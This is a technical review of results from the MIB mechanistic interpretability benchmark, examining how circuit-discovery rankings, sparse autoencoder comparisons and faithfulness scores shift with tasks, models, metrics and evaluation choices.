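| Method | Mean CMD (lower is better) | Mean CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 0.027 | 1.59 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.030 | 1.83 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.037 | 1.59 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.037 | 1.55 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.040 | 1.75 |
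| IPE | 0.377 | 1.01 |

Mondorf and colleagues say that the hybrid ensemble has the best CPR and the best CMD on the leaderboard. The CPR claim is well supported for these cells, because the hybrid ensemble beats the baseline in all three. On CMD, it ties the baseline at 0.03 in their own table, and the difference of 0.003 above is within the rounding error. Their tuning may explain why only CPR improved. They chose edge-pruning settings that minimised CMD minus CPR, and because CPR varies much more than CMD between methods, minimising that difference mostly means raising CPR.

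The choice of test set also matters. Arad and colleagues label their results as private, but their scores for the EAP-IG-inputs baseline match the public-test scores that Mondorf and colleagues copied from the original MIB paper. With those scores, the baseline's average CMD is 0.043, and the hybrid ensemble seems to beat it. The ensemble's advantage disappears when private scores are used for both methods.

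IPE is a clear example of a ranking that depends on the language model. On IOI with GPT-2, it has a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02, better than the baseline on CPR and level with it on CMD. On IOI with Qwen, its CPR is 0.35, not far above the 0.28 of a random circuit. Brunello and colleagues suggest that their search finds too few edges in Qwen because it has more layers and so many more possible paths. A paper that tested only GPT-2 on IOI, the field's most familiar example, would have missed this weakness. (Arad and colleagues print IPE's CMD score for MCQA, 0.54, in the arithmetic column, so anyone calculating averages from their table should correct for that.)

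Nikankin and colleagues submitted scores for nine task-model pairs, more than any other team, and one high score raises their average considerably. Their CMD on MCQA with Llama is 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. Their other eight scores are all 0.08 or lower.

| Mean CMD | Nikankin and colleagues | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine cells | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.047 | 0.041 |
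| Without MCQA on Llama | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.030 |

Excluding one cell moves the entry from last place to a virtual tie with EAP-IG-inputs. The baselines in this comparison are probably public-test scores, so small differences mean little, but the 0.45 has much too large an effect for that to matter. It would be wrong to exclude the cell just because its score is bad, since the method may really fail there. The nine separate scores are more useful than either average, because someone who plans to use the method on Llama needs to know about the failure, while someone working with a smaller model may not care.

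A more controlled comparison by Nikankin and colleagues shows how small the improvement in CMD is. They built circuits for six cells from the same kind of edge scores, once with greedy selection and once with their best method for CMD. Their method did better in four cells, but average CMD worsened slightly, from 0.0754 to 0.0767, because its losses on Gemma were larger than its gains elsewhere. They say it helps most with smaller circuits, where an improvement would barely change CMD.

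Their greedy baseline also differs from MIB's published results for nominally the same scoring method. On IOI with Gemma, its CPR is 5.62, compared with 3.20 in the MIB table. This difference of 2.4 is about twice the gap between EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations for the same task and model. The rule for selecting edges may be responsible, since Arad and colleagues describe taking the top-scoring components. Mondorf and colleagues also could not reproduce the baselines precisely. Researchers testing a new method should therefore run the baseline themselves with the same code, rather than copy its score from another paper.

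When Arad and colleagues published the standings for the workshop in November 2025, they concluded that there was no clear winner and that the best method seemed to depend on the metric. The hybrid ensemble had the strongest CPR overall, while Nikankin and colleagues' entry had especially strong CMD scores. The leaderboard remained open to new entries.

### Gaps that survive every choice of cells

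Mueller and colleagues draw a more positive conclusion from MIB, saying its results increase their confidence that the field has made real progress. They found that some methods clearly outperform others, that integrated gradients improve on plain attribution patching, and that edge-level circuits beat node-level ones.

If one method beats another in every cell, it also has the better average on any set of those cells, so task selection cannot reverse their order. A benchmark consisting only of a cell it loses would reverse the order. The table lists comparisons that EAP-IG-inputs wins in every cell. The comparisons with IFR and NAP-IG cover the eight cells for GPT-2, Qwen and Llama.

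| EAP-IG-inputs compared with | Score | Cells won | Smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | CMD | 11 of 11 | 0.52 |
| IFR | CMD | 8 of 8 | 0.22 |
| NAP-IG | CMD | 8 of 8 | 0.10 |
| EAP | CPR | 11 of 11 | 0.05 |

Plain EAP and EAP-IG-activations also beat the random circuit, IFR and NAP-IG on CMD in all of these cells. The broad division between good and bad methods is therefore reliable, and these leads are much larger than the differences among the top three.

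Edges beat nodes on CMD but not always on CPR, where NAP-IG, a node method, leads for MCQA. The evidence that integrated gradients help is strongest on CPR. Their smallest lead there is 0.05, for MCQA on Llama, and a new set of 50 questions might reverse it. Outside MCQA, the lead is at least 0.16. On CMD, integrated gradients help on average across the benchmark but not on Llama.

A researcher with a new circuit-discovery method can run the same check by comparing its score in each cell with those of EAP and both integrated-gradients forms, then counting the cells it wins. If it wins every cell, it beats these methods however the cells are chosen or weighted. Otherwise, any claim that it is better should name the tasks, language models and score for which that holds.

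## Where sparse autoencoders rank in MIB's causal variable track

MIB's causal variable track tests how well a method finds the part of an activation vector that holds a given quantity. It compares SAE latents with simpler alternatives, including the individual entries of the vector, which MIB calls neurons. Mueller and colleagues' main finding is that SAE latents are no better than neurons.

### Swapping the carried 1

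Each test begins with a causal model, a short program that describes how the language model might solve the task. For two-digit addition, the program adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 or 0, and adds the carry to the tens digits.

An interchange intervention gives one variable the value it would have on a different input. Suppose the base input is 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and the counterfactual input is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. If the program runs on 17 + 25 but takes its carry from 30 + 47, it outputs 32 instead of 42.

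The experimenter then tries the same swap in the language model. They run the model on 30 + 47, store the part of the activation vector that supposedly holds the carry, and insert it into the run on 17 + 25. An answer of 32 matches the program's output. An answer of 42 means the swap had too little effect, and 77 would mean it copied over the whole second problem. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of input pairs on which the program and the language model give the same answer after the swap. Mueller and colleagues use only pairs for which the language model answers both original questions correctly.

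The two multiple-choice tasks, MCQA and ARC (Easy), each have two variables, the position of the right answer and its letter. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives an example. The base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The counterfactual question uses K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. Swapping in only the counterfactual's position should produce A, the fourth letter in the base question, while swapping in only its letter should produce D.

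The track also includes RAVEL, the dataset behind SAEBench's RAVEL metric. The variables are a city's country, continent and language. Another test in the track, indirect object identification, has no SAE results.

### What each method swaps

MIB compares five ways of choosing what to swap:

- Whole vector: swap everything.
- Neuron mask: learn which entries of the vector to swap.
- Principal component mask: learn which principal components to swap. These are the directions along which activations vary most.
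- SAE mask: learn which SAE latents to swap.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS): learn new directions specifically for the variable.

The three masks are trained on input pairs with known correct outputs, so even the SAE method uses supervision to select its latents. DAS also uses supervision to learn its directions.

DAS can separate variables that share the same neurons, which is the main motivation in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). For example, the sum of two neurons might represent the carry, while their difference represents another variable. If the neurons are (3, 1) on the base input and (0, 2) on the counterfactual, the correct swap uses the counterfactual's sum, 2, and keeps the base's difference, also 2, which gives (2, 0). A neuron mask can produce only (0, 1), (3, 2) or (0, 2), and none of these has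 both a sum of 2 and a difference of 2.

DAS makes the right swap by calculating

new vector = h_b + PPᵀ(h_c − h_b)

where h_b and h_c are the base and counterfactual vectors, and the columns of P are the learned directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1. In the example, P has one column, (1, 1)/√2, and the formula gives (2, 0).

### SAE latents against neurons

Mueller and colleagues test each method at every layer, choose the best token position for each layer, and report the average score over layers and the score at the best layer. The table averages these scores over variables and over the two models with SAE results, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, with the best-layer score in parentheses. The ARC scores come from Mueller and colleagues, and the others from Arad and colleagues.

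| Task (comparisons) | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC easy (4) | 82 (91) | 75 (90) | 75 (91) | 63 (80) | 55 (87) |
| MCQA (4) | 86 (95) | 75 (89) | 57 (88) | 66 (80) | 57 (86) |
| RAVEL (6) | 65 (73) | 59 (66) | 54 (61) | 56 (62) | 48 (58) |
| Addition (2) | 43 (50) | 40 (51) | 35 (50) | 35 (50) | 32 (40) |

Each combination of task, language model and variable gives one comparison, making 16 in total. Averaged across layers, neurons score higher than SAE latents in all 16, by a mean of about 7 points. On the best layer, neurons score higher in 13. SAE latents score higher in the other three, all on Gemma and all by one point. With 1,000 test pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so those three are effectively ties.

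Neurons score higher than SAEs on every task under both summaries, so SAEs would rank below neurons on any selection of these tasks, as long as both models and all of a task's variables are included. "No better than neurons" is a cautious description, because SAE latents are usually worse.

Individual scores are less stable than this ranking. An earlier version of the MIB paper has different scores for every task except ARC. In that version, neurons win 14 of the 16 layer averages and 11 of the 16 best-layer comparisons. Some scores changed greatly between versions. For the answer letter in MCQA on Gemma, the best-layer score for principal components rose from 79 to 96. MCQA's test sets are so small that any one of its scores is weak evidence.

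### SAE latents against principal components

Whether SAE latents or principal components rank higher depends much more on the task. Averaged over layers, principal components score higher in all four ARC comparisons, by 8 to 17 points. SAE latents score higher in all six RAVEL comparisons and in three of the four on MCQA. A benchmark with only ARC's school science questions would therefore rank SAE latents below principal components, while one with only RAVEL's facts about cities would rank them above.

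The evidence for the RAVEL half of this reversal is weak, because the SAEs lead by only 1 to 3 points. In the earlier scores, they win one of the six RAVEL comparisons, lose three and tie two. Their deficit on ARC is much harder to attribute to chance.

The ranking also depends on whether results are averaged across layers or taken from the best layer. Over all 16 comparisons, SAE latents beat principal components on ten layer averages and lose on five. On the best layer, they win four and lose nine. Most of the change comes from MCQA, where principal components do badly at many layers but well at their best one. *PLOT* (2026) reports a similar result for MCQA on Gemma-2-2B, where accuracy averaged over five seeds is 0.857 for principal components and 0.756 for SAE latents.

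### Average layer or best layer

DAS has a higher layer average than the whole vector in all 18 comparisons, including two on Qwen-2.5, which has no SAE results. On the best layer, the whole vector scores higher in four comparisons and ties in two. The table shows the scores for ARC on Gemma.

| Variable | Summary | DAS | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | Average layer | 88 | 63 |
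| Answer letter | Best layer | 94 | 100 |
| Answer position | Average layer | 76 | 43 |
| Answer position | Best layer | 88 | 74 |

All four of DAS's losses are on the answer letter, where the whole vector is almost guaranteed a near-perfect score. At the end of the last layer, the vector at the final token determines the model's next word. Copying all of it from the counterfactual run therefore produces the counterfactual answer, which is the output the test expects. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove more generally, in *Whose Effect Is It?*, that replacing this vector has the same effect as replacing the entire input. A score of 100 here is not evidence that a method has isolated the variable.

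The answer position is a better test, because copying the whole vector can transfer the counterfactual's letter along with its position. DAS leads on this variable under both summaries. SAE latents, even at their best layers, score below the whole vector in all four position comparisons on ARC and MCQA. This may be partly because an SAE's latents only approximate the activation vector, so swapping them cannot transfer everything in it.

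The best-layer score suits someone who needs one place to read or edit a variable, though taking the maximum over many layers favours scores that are high by chance. The layer average rewards a method that works at many depths, but it includes layers where the model may not yet have computed the variable and a low score would be correct. Neither summary shows how a method's score changes with depth or token position. Publishing the score at every layer and position would show this.

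A high layer average for DAS can also be misleading. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping separate parts of a vector add up to the effect of swapping all of it. Suppose swapping a learned part moves the model's preference towards the new answer by 6, and swapping the rest moves it back by 2. Swapping the whole vector then moves it by 4. If a shift of 5 is needed to change the answer, swapping the learned part changes the answer but swapping the whole vector doesn't.

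In their experiments, DAS trained with the usual cross-entropy loss had a larger effect than copying the whole state at most places in the network, including places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect the network itself produces. Training that rewards larger effects can therefore find directions that change the output strongly without isolating the variable any better.

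Some of DAS's 25-point lead on the answer letter in the table above may have this cause. Mueller and colleagues explain the lead differently. They say that one vector holds both the letter and the position, and that DAS separates them while the whole-vector swap cannot. The published accuracies fit both explanations. Researchers could retrain DAS on MIB with the alternative objective and see how much of the lead remains. The same check would be useful for the neuron mask, which was also trained to maximise agreement and averages 82 on this variable, compared with 63 for the whole vector.

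### What the comparison did not vary

Mueller and colleagues used ready-made SAEs, from Gemma Scope for Gemma and Llama Scope for Llama. Gemma Scope's SAEs use the JumpReLU design, so the results don't cover Matryoshka SAEs, which lead on most of SAEBench's metrics. The results are stronger evidence about these two public collections than about SAEs in general.

The amount of training data may also affect the gap. A mask over SAE latents has far more entries than a mask over neurons, so learning it may require more examples.

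| Task | Training examples available | Neurons' average lead over SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| MCQA | 110 | 9.3 points |
| ARC easy | 2,251 | 11.5 points |
| Addition | 34,400 | 5.0 points |
| RAVEL | 100,000 | 2.8 points |

The lead is smaller on the two tasks with the most data, but the four tasks differ in many other ways, so this doesn't establish that the amount of data is the cause. Training the RAVEL masks on progressively smaller samples would be an easy way to test that.

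The researchers also chose the variables. If a language model solves a task differently from the program, no method should be able to find the program's variable. This may be true of addition on Gemma, where all five methods average between 29 and 33. These scores barely distinguish the methods, and a score might be low because the hypothesis about the model is wrong rather than because the method is poor.

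### Are SAEs meant for unknown concepts?

A defender of SAEs could object that the track tests them on the wrong kind of task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs' negative results come from tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, such as detecting it or steering a model towards it. They think SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody has specified. They cite a study of how a model writes rhyming couplets. Latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and further interventions confirmed this.

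Peng and colleagues do not discuss MIB, but their distinction applies to it because every variable in the track is known beforehand. They also explain that a mediocre latent might still be useful for discovery, since a researcher can check the resulting hypothesis afterwards without relying on that latent. But an unreliable latent directly harms detection or steering.

The objection is a good reason not to treat DAS's lead as a general defeat for SAEs, because DAS needs someone to name a variable first. It is weaker against the comparison with neurons, because the neuron mask and the SAE mask receive the same kind of supervision, and nobody trained the neurons to be interpretable. If a supervised search can't find SAE latents that capture the answer's position, a researcher browsing those latents without knowing what to look for would probably struggle too.

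The lack of supervision in training doesn't explain the low rank of SAEs either. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests another unsupervised method, MFA, which describes activations by the region they fall in and by directions within that region. On MIB's validation data, MFA beat SAEs and principal components by 3 to 16 points on RAVEL, and beat the neuron mask in five of six comparisons. It also beat SAEs by up to 15 points on MCQA.

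Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider work on known concepts more important, and they don't rule out SAEs becoming competitive for that work. MIB's results are strong evidence against using these particular SAEs to isolate a named variable, but weak evidence about their value for exploration. A direct test of exploration would give researchers the latents without naming the variable and count how often they found it.

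### The BlackboxNLP entries

Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered this track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP contest, submitting two extensions of DAS. Their orthogonal featurizer adds a tanh function, which compresses large values, and their non-linear featurizer also adds a small neural network during training. The table gives the scores that Arad and colleagues report for Llama-3.1, with the best layer in parentheses.

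| Variable | SAE latents | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, continent | 64 (72) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| RAVEL, country | 50 (57) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| RAVEL, language | 55 (57) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| MCQA, position | 58 (65) | 77 (91) | not entered | 81 (94) |
| MCQA, letter | 80 (99) | 94 (100) | not entered | 95 (100) |
| Addition, carry | 38 (55) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not entered |

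The gains are large on RAVEL under both summaries, but they are small on MCQA, and there are none on the carry. The team also entered MCQA on Qwen, where its layer averages were 0 to 4 points above those of DAS, but it submitted nothing for Gemma or ARC. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that the new methods beat DAS on RAVEL with Llama than that they beat it in general.

Greater flexibility also makes it easier for a map to score well without finding the variable in the language model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports near-perfect interchange accuracy on indirect object identification with an eight-layer non-linear map, even when the language model had random weights. A random model cannot do the task, so the map itself must have learned the variable. Arad and colleagues raise this concern about the contest entries and call for more controls.

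The entries are much simpler than an eight-layer map, and the orthogonal version does as well on RAVEL as the one with the extra network, so the network's flexibility probably doesn't explain the gains there. Running both featurizers on a randomly initialised copy of Llama would test this more directly. If they still scored well, their lead over DAS would not be evidence that they had found variables the trained model uses.

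## Whether circuit rankings survive other evaluation choices

MIB's circuit ranking changes with the tasks, the language models and the choice between CPR and CMD. Mueller and colleagues hold several other choices fixed. They test every circuit by replacing activations outside it with counterfactual ones, measure circuit size in edges, pair each prompt with the same counterfactual every time, and evaluate every method at the same ten sizes. Other researchers have varied all of these choices.

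Changing an evaluation setting might change the circuit a method returns, or it might change which method scores highest. A change in the circuit is a problem for anyone who wants to know how a model performs a task, but it doesn't necessarily affect the ranking, since one method could score highest under every setting even as its circuits change. Most of the published evidence concerns changes in circuits rather than in the order of methods.

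### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

This concern goes back to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), which compared how seven earlier papers had ablated models to test or find circuits. No two used the same procedure. Miller and colleagues then rescored a published GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) without changing the circuit. Its discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name, based on replacing whole components with average activations at particular token positions.

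Ablating edges instead of components gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when the token positions were kept. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every position. The score also depends on whether preferences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the average preferences gives 2/2.5, or 80%, while averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%.

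These tests change the score of a single circuit, so they don't show that one discovery method overtakes another. But they make it risky to compare scores from papers with different procedures.

### What replaces an ablated activation

Miller and colleagues also give an example in which the correct circuit depends on the ablation. They used a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program, not training. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Swapping in that edge's activation from another input therefore changes nothing, so with this ablation the circuit doesn't need the edge. The circuit does need it if the activation is set to zero, because the model then loses the positions.

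Earlier researchers had tested three discovery methods on this model and a similar one. The methods searched by swapping activations, or by approximating a swap, but they were scored against the circuit required under zero ablation, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues instead scored them against the circuit required under swapped activations, and changed two of the methods to work on edges rather than whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. Differences between the methods on the original test are therefore poor evidence that one is better, but the scoring change may not explain all of those differences, because the switch to edges could also have helped. The result comes from only two toy models.

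A similar mismatch affects MIB. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) has an average CMD of 0.075 over the 11 cells when it searches with counterfactual activations and 0.191 when it searches with average activations (lower is better). The counterfactual version does better in every cell, so no choice among these tasks can reverse the result. But Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also uses counterfactual activations. Testing both sets of circuits with both kinds of activation would show how much of the gap comes from this match between search and test.

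The choice of replacement can affect results more than the choice of method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026; first released in October 2025), a variance analysis, tested several forms of EAP on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The Greater-Than task asks for a year later than the one in the prompt.

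| Method and replacement | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| EAP-IG-activations, counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, average | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, average at each position | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

With counterfactual activations, the three methods are nearly tied, even though they return quite different circuits. Changing the replacement activations for EAP-IG-inputs can double its error on Greater-Than. None of these circuits has more than 33 edges, and on two of the tasks their predictions usually differ from the model's. The tie may therefore not hold for larger and better circuits.

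### Whether to ablate nodes or edges

Mueller and colleagues think node-level methods probably do badly because MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, which quickly uses up the number of edges a circuit is allowed. The finding that edge methods beat node methods on CMD therefore depends partly on how MIB measures size. A researcher who only wants a short list of important attention heads might prefer to count nodes, and MIB's ranking doesn't show which method would do best by that measure.

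A looser test can also make a circuit look far better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) scored the same circuits in two ways. The strict test kept only the edges the discovery method had selected. The loose test kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The loose test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because information could travel along edges that were not in the circuit.

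Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits with ACDC, which goes through the edges in turn and removes each one whose ablation barely changes the model's output. They also compared ACDC with EAP-IG on a copying task, using circuits of the same size. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept only 2–15%. They point out that EAP-IG scores edges independently, so its top edges may not connect into a working circuit.

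In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They ran both methods on 14 tasks, again with circuits of equal size and a strict edge-level test on all but one task. EAP-IG's circuits matched the model's behaviour better than ACDC's on 12 of the 14.

The order of the two methods therefore reverses between the studies, but the cause is unclear because the studies also differ in other ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues matched the circuit size to ACDC's output after tuning its threshold, which may favour ACDC. Geng and colleagues used the size of a previously known circuit and limited each run to 30 minutes, which may hurt ACDC because it is slow. They also used smaller language models. MIB can't settle the question because its baselines don't include ACDC. Running both methods on the same models and tasks, at both choices of size, would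 separate these explanations.

### Which prompts the researcher samples

A discovery method averages each edge's effect over a sample of prompts, so a different sample can produce a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and with EAP's approximation it often exceeded the mean.

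Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new samples from each dataset with replacement and reran the circuit search on each one. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number found in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56 with resampling, compared with 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. The resampling and paraphrasing averages are not fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement. A sample drawn with replacement also contains only about 63% of the original prompts, with some repeated, so part of the instability may come from having fewer distinct prompts.

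Prompt wording can affect circuits more than an overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing suggests. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (June 2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher searched for a circuit on each prompt separately. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped heavily within a group but almost not at all between groups. A search that averages over many templates can return a fairly stable mixture of these circuits and hide the difference.

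Wu and colleagues also proposed CEAP as a replacement for EAP-IG. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient across the steps, while CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the gradient for that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 while the gradient is 1, then from 3 to 4 while the gradient is 5. The output changes by 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8, which is CEAP's score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 4 by the average gradient of 3, which gives 12.

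Wu and colleagues ran CEAP and EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 prompts for each template, across several models and tasks. Overall, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and the two methods were about equally faithful. The overlap results rank the methods by stability, but they don't show that a new sample of prompts would change their ranking by faithfulness.

Wu and colleagues also explain that the faithfulness score for a single prompt can be extreme because it is a ratio, which can be huge when the full model's effect is tiny. If that effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two effects differ by only 0.20. In one of their examples, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 as they added more edges. Miller and colleagues had found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands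 of percent, and division by a tiny number could explain those too. A few such prompts could decide the order of two methods if a researcher averaged the percentages, so it is safer to average the effects before dividing.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether different circuits represent different mechanisms. They had models copy a token that followed an earlier sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. They ran ACDC three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five token sets (four frequency bands and a mixed control), producing 75 circuits.

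The average overlap between two circuits from the same band ranged from 0.39 in the largest model to 0.80 in the smallest. For circuits from different bands, it was 0.01 to 0.03 lower. This difference could look like evidence that the models handle rare and common words differently.

To test whether some edges specifically help with rare words, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found for only one. The added edges helped the other conditions 81–97% as much as their own, whereas edges specific to rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

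The same tests did detect separate mechanisms in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. The study shows that low overlap is weak evidence of a different explanation, at least for this copying task. A benchmark that scores methods by how well their edges match one reference circuit could therefore penalise a method for finding an equally good alternative.

### Where the size threshold lies

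Most discovery methods rank edges and then keep only those above some cutoff. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) isolated the effect of this cutoff by pruning a single graph of scored connections for each prompt with nine combinations of thresholds. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 on Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh chose combinations that were strict about nodes and lenient about edges, or the reverse, so more ordinary threshold changes might produce more similar circuits. The paper doesn't compare discovery methods, so it doesn't show whether these differences would change their rankings.

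*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) is the widest study of this kind. It examines whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation of a model with a regulator. Mahale combined seven choices, with options taken from published software, and ran 15,840 combinations on GPT-2 and the IOI task. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how large the circuit is.

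Fewer than half of the combinations (7,561) produced a circuit that met the inclusion rule. The median overlap between two of these circuits was 4%, and 73% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement was that a widely distributed circuit in the early layers was responsible, and the next most common was that a sparse circuit in the late layers was. The table shows how often statements still differed when Mahale compared only circuits that shared one of the choices or were the same size.

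| What the two circuits share | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Prompt template | 72.3% |
| Type of counterfactual prompt | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

Circuit size affects disagreement far more than any other factor. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, so many of the contradictions are between a very small circuit and a very large one. At a fixed size, the statements disagreed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, but 27% is still high for an official explanation.

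Mahale also found that the prompts one circuit answered correctly barely predicted which prompts another would get right. The circuits therefore don't all do the same job, unlike those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method, ablation and threshold fixed for each model, while Mahale varied all of them. Mahale's result comes from one small model and one task, and it shows only that the circuits differ. Mahale did not examine which discovery method is best.

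MIB scores each method at ten circuit sizes instead of choosing a single threshold. This removes the largest source of disagreement in Mahale's table, but the ranking then depends on how much weight each size gets.

### MIB's test against a known circuit

None of these studies shows whether a more faithful circuit is closer to the true circuit. MIB's one direct test uses InterpBench, the model with a known IOI circuit. Mueller and colleagues score each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing averages 0.5.

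The table compares this score with CMD for the same task on GPT-2.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, optimised activations | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
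| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

EAP-IG-inputs has the best average CMD of the methods with scores in all 11 cells, but it is only joint sixth at finding the true edges, as measured by AUROC. EAP with average activations has a better AUROC despite a much worse CMD. Exact edge patching has the best CMD in the table but the worst AUROC, lower even than the score for random edges.

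Excluding random edges leaves ten methods, which form 45 pairs. The two scores agree on the better method in 19 pairs, disagree in 19, and tie in seven. That is no better than chance, but nine of the disagreements involve exact edge patching. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain its poor result. Without it, the scores agree on 19 pairs and disagree on ten. Eight of those ten involve EAP with average or optimised activations, and a test based on counterfactual activations may put these variants at a disadvantage.

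The comparison is also limited because AUROC and CMD were measured on different language models, and because AUROC covers the whole ranking of edges while CMD mostly reflects large circuits. AUROC also looks noisy, since random edges should score about 0.5 but three random draws averaged 0.44. The gap of 0.07 between EAP-IG-inputs and EAP with average activations is about as large as that error, and it comes from a single known circuit. The test is too small to overturn MIB's ranking, but it gives little support to the idea that the method with the best CMD is also best at finding the true circuit. Publishing CMD for InterpBench and adding more models with known circuits would make a much better test.

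### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Geng and colleagues tested faithfulness on a larger scale. Ten of their 14 tasks use small models built to contain a known circuit. The other four use pretrained language models in which earlier researchers had found a circuit by hand. They ran each of four methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP) 30 times on each task, which produced 1,680 circuits. Edge-SP learns a mask over edges.

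Geng and colleagues then compared pairs of circuits that had the same size and came from the same method. On 100 validation prompts, they measured faithfulness by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. On 100 different prompts, they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. On Greater-Than, they checked instead whether the year was late enough. They call it a misranking when the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on this second test.

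The table shows the percentage of circuit pairs that faithfulness ranked in the wrong order. The replacement used to calculate faithfulness varied, but the one used to decide which circuit was worse stayed the same.

| Method | Pretrained: other prompts | Average | Zero | Built-in circuit: other prompts | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 29.5 |
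| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 51.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 38.9 |

A score unrelated to quality would misrank about half of the untied pairs. Faithfulness under zero ablation is not much better than that on the pretrained models. But part of the increase from left to right comes from defining "worse" with activations from other prompts. If Geng and colleagues had used zero ablation to decide which circuit was worse, it would probably have looked more reliable.

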